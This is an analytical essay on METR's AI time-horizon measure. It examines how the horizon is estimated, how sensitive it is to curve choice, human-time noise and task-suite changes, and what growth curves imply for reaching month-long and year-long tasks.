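Many developers no longer publish their training compute, so forecasters often plot capability against release date instead. The best-known example is METR's plot of time horizon, the task length at which a system succeeds half the time.

METR's suite has about 230 tasks from about 80 families, which take people from one second to more than 20 hours. METR measures the length of most tasks as the geometric mean of the times skilled people took when they succeeded. Nguyen and Fithian report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of the tasks had no usable human time, so METR uses an expert's estimate for those. Each AI system then attempts every task several times.

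METR fits the sigmoid described earlier to each system's results, picking the time horizon $h$ and the slope $\beta$ that make the observed successes and failures most probable. A task from a family of $m$ tasks gets a weight of $1/\sqrt m$, so that large families don't dominate. The length of task that the system completes 80% of the time follows from the same two settings:

$$h_{80} = h\left(\tfrac14\right)^{1/\beta}$$

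METR computes an interval by randomly drawing task families with replacement, then tasks within them, then attempts, and refitting the curve each time. It estimates the doubling time by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons against release date. The fits for individual systems don't use release dates, so, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, they don't force the horizons to grow exponentially.

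### Choices that move the estimate

In a March 2026 research note, METR examined how much other reasonable choices would change its results. The note focuses on Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model with a horizon of about 12 hours, because that horizon was the closest to the end of the task suite.

In one experiment, changing every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success lowered a system's horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though its record could only have improved. The horizon is the task length at which the fitted curve predicts 50% success. The original sigmoid predicts that a strong system will succeed almost every time on very short tasks, but real systems occasionally fail them. If the curve predicts 99.9% success and the system achieves 90%, the log loss is more than double what it would be for a prediction of 90%. Minimizing the loss therefore makes the curve shallower,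 which moves its 50% point towards longer tasks. With the short failures removed, the curve can be steeper, which shortens the horizon.

METR tried about a dozen types of curve. Across them, Claude Opus 4.6's estimated 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5, and its 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. When METR left out one family of tasks at a time and predicted the results on it, sigmoids that shared one slope across all systems predicted best.

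A few tasks can also change a horizon estimate a lot. The model's horizon fell from 12 hours to just over 7 when only METR's private tasks were used, mainly because it had done very well on five public machine-learning tasks. For most other systems, the change was within 5% to 10%.

The human times are noisy as well. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are probably overestimates, just as the highest of many noisy reward scores is probably too high. To estimate the effect, METR added more noise, measured how the horizon changed, and extended the trend back to zero noise. With METR's usual curve, this method suggested that the model's horizon should be 25% to 40% lower. But the correction is itself an extrapolation, and adding about as much noise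 as the data already contain changed the horizon by between 0% and 150%.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis from the end of November, found another error in the opposite direction. METR's human times come only from successful attempts. Counting failed attempts too raises the tasks' estimated difficulty, which raises horizons by 28% to 47%. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals by 14%. A systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3.

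The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of this reanalysis. That makes sense, because multiplying every horizon by 2.3 doesn't change the growth rate. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, this multiplication shifts the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by about four months.

An error that grows with task length would be more serious. ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger people attempted the harder tasks. If the people who completed the longest tasks were twice as fast as those who completed one-hour tasks, a measured rise from 1 hour to 27 hours would actually be a rise from 1 hour to 54 hours. The true doubling time would then be 17% shorter than the measured one.

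### When equal steps are not equally hard

The trend also depends on how task length relates to difficulty. METR had tried fitting a separate flexible curve to each system, without much success. Nguyen and Fithian fitted one flexible curve to all 26 systems, so each part of the curve was based on far more data. This curve predicted held-out results better than METR's standard approach. Apart from a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty was close to linear in the logarithm of task length.

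The flat stretch covers almost four doublings, so a trend fitted to systems in that range may be a poor guide to later progress. But the flat stretch can't explain the past year's fast growth, because the leading systems' horizons were already well above 30 minutes.

The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, and another flat stretch could lie beyond that range. Cotra argues that month-long software projects can often be divided among several people, while an eight-hour task is harder to divide. If agents could always divide projects, a system that reliably completed 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any length. Cotra expects this to work only partly, since dividing a six-month project cleanly might take two months. Even so, the ability to divide long projects is a specific reason why horizons might jump where nobody has data.

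### Four curves through the same points

Even if we knew every horizon exactly, we would still have to decide how to continue the trend. A Bayesian reanalysis in February 2026 estimated task difficulty, system ability and growth together, using four types of growth curve. One had a constant doubling time, two could speed up, and one levelled off. All four had a Brier score of 0.067 on METR's results and similar scores on held-out data, but their forecasts were very different. The curve that levelled off almost never reached a horizon of one month, while the others all reached it eventually. Adding data from 2019 onwards didn't show which curve was right.

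METR argues for an exponential trend because it fitted the horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date. METR rejects a levelling-off curve, both because growth has shown no sign of slowing and because the early part of such a curve looks exponential, so tiny changes in the data would produce very different ceilings. That sensitivity is a good reason not to estimate a ceiling from these data, but it doesn't show that no ceiling exists.

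The latest figures come from METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The next table shows how long it would take to go from 27 hours to a month of full-time work (167 hours) and to a year (2,000 hours). The last row uses the seven-month doubling time that Kwa and colleagues found in 2025.

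| Growth | Months to 167 hours | Months to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months, each doubling 10% faster than the last | 8.7 | 17 |
| 3.6 months, constant | 9.5 | 22 |
| 3.6 months, each doubling 10% slower than the last | 10.3 | 29 |
| 7 months, constant | 18.4 | 43 |

Getting to 167 hours takes 2.6 doublings, so the forecast depends mainly on the current doubling time. Whether growth is speeding up or slowing down changes the forecast by only about a month. For 2,000 hours, which takes 6.2 doublings, it changes the forecast by a year.

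### A faster trend or a different ruler

Some of the drop in doubling time, from 207 days in early 2025 to about 110 days now, may come from a change in the tasks rather than faster progress. When METR introduced a larger task suite in January 2026, it estimated a doubling time since 2023 of 165 days with the old tasks and 131 with the new ones (METR, 2026). The estimate for the whole period since 2019 stayed at about 196 days.

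Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared the horizons of seven systems on both suites. A doubling on the old suite corresponded to a 2.3-fold rise on the new one (95% interval 2.0 to 2.6). Switching suites alone would therefore shorten a measured doubling time from 165 days to 137. The November update uses new tasks again, so its doubling time is not directly comparable with the original one.

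Other benchmarks provide some independent evidence of faster progress. The research organisation Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three measures of capability, mostly in programming and mathematics. A fourth measure didn't show this speed-up, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a test for acceleration had little statistical power. Epoch AI also warns that developers have targeted programming and mathematics because programs can check answers automatically, and that progress in other abilities may not have sped up in the same way.

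Cotra's forecasts show how hard it is to know when to revise a forecast. In January 2026, her median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. After Claude Opus 4.6 measured at 12 hours, she raised it to more than 100 hours. At the current rate, the November figure of 27 hours would grow to about 35 by the end of December, which is within her original range of 15 to 40 hours. The new tasks may not be comparable with the old ones, and she had other reasons for the revision, including agents that had built large pieces of software. Still, the January forecast now looks better than the revised one, which relied partly on one very imprecise measurement.

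### Work that no program can grade

METR's time horizon describes tasks with checkable answers. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the November update also included work that requires judgement. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A 27-hour horizon on checkable tasks therefore doesn't predict how models would perform in a research job that includes such work.

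In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tried to measure the gap with internal data that OpenAI and Google published. Naam converted models' scores on a general capability index into METR horizons at 80% success, then compared these with the task lengths the companies reported for their own work. The converted horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

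A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months of progress at the current rate. The exact ratio deserves little weight, because the calculation compares results across different tasks and graders and relies on an index that was not designed to measure task length. But the direction agrees with METR's finding that agents do worse on messy tasks, and much worse when someone judges the whole result instead of running automatic tests. Developers could use a horizon measured on their own work to forecast that work, if they had enough past results to test whether its trend was stable.

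### An audit of the evidence

Costa set out to forecast capability milestones but concluded that there was too little public data for the planned analysis. The resulting audit covers 62 AI systems up to August 2026. Only seven had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. Compute was missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every closed system from 2026, and none of the 35 systems with public weights had a METR time horizon. A forecast of time horizon from compute would therefore have to rely on seven systems, selected partly by what developers chose to disclose.

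Some of that gap comes from the choice of sample. METR's list of updates includes several models with public weights, such as DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, but the audit took its horizons from the second version of METR's suite. Adding results from the first version might bring the sample above seven systems, though horizons measured on different versions of the suite may not be comparable.

The audit also found that 52 of 71 quantitative results, or 73%, came from METR. This probably overstates the concentration, because the record contains METR measurements for 26 systems at both 50% and 80% success, which would account for all 52. Counting each system once would reduce METR's share to 26 of 45, or 58%. Costa's main point still holds, because results from one set of tasks can share the same errors however many systems METR tests. Measurements from a second organisation with its own long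 tasks and human completion times would help more than further measurements from METR.

Connecting old and new benchmarks also requires testing more systems on both than evaluators usually do. With seven systems on both suites, Costa could reliably detect a change in the scale only if it was about 25% or larger. Detecting a 10% change would take about 31 systems, assuming similar noise and a similar spread of scores. This suggests that evaluators could inexpensively improve the connection by running a few dozen older systems, both weak and strong, on each replacement suite.

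### What the published intervals include

METR's intervals for individual systems reflect uncertainty from which tasks happened to be in the suite and from random variation between repeated attempts. They leave out most of the other errors in this table.

| Source of error | In the interval? | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks from the same kinds of work | Yes | Often a factor of 2 either way |
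| Luck in repeated attempts | Yes | Part of the same interval |
| Shape of the success curve | No | Up to 35% lower for recent systems |
| Noise in human times | No | 25% to 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6 with METR's usual curve |
| Failed human attempts | No | 28% to 47% higher |
| Systematic error in human times | No | A factor of 2.3 either way |
| Replacing the task suite | No | Doubling time since 2023 of 131 days instead of 165 |
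| Work unlike the tasks in the suite | No | Unknown, perhaps a factor of 30 or more |
| A change in the growth trend | No | Unknown |

The errors can't simply be added up, because some overlap and others partly cancel. METR concluded in its note that reasonable changes to the analysis usually keep the estimated horizon inside its intervals. That is reassuring about the horizon on METR's own tasks, but the intervals are so wide that the test is easy to pass.

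If the starting horizon of 27 hours could be wrong by a factor of two, reaching 167 hours would take 6 to 13 months at a constant doubling time of 3.6 months, or 11 to 25 months at a doubling time of seven months. The combined range is May 2027 to the start of 2029, and applies only to software tasks that a program can check.
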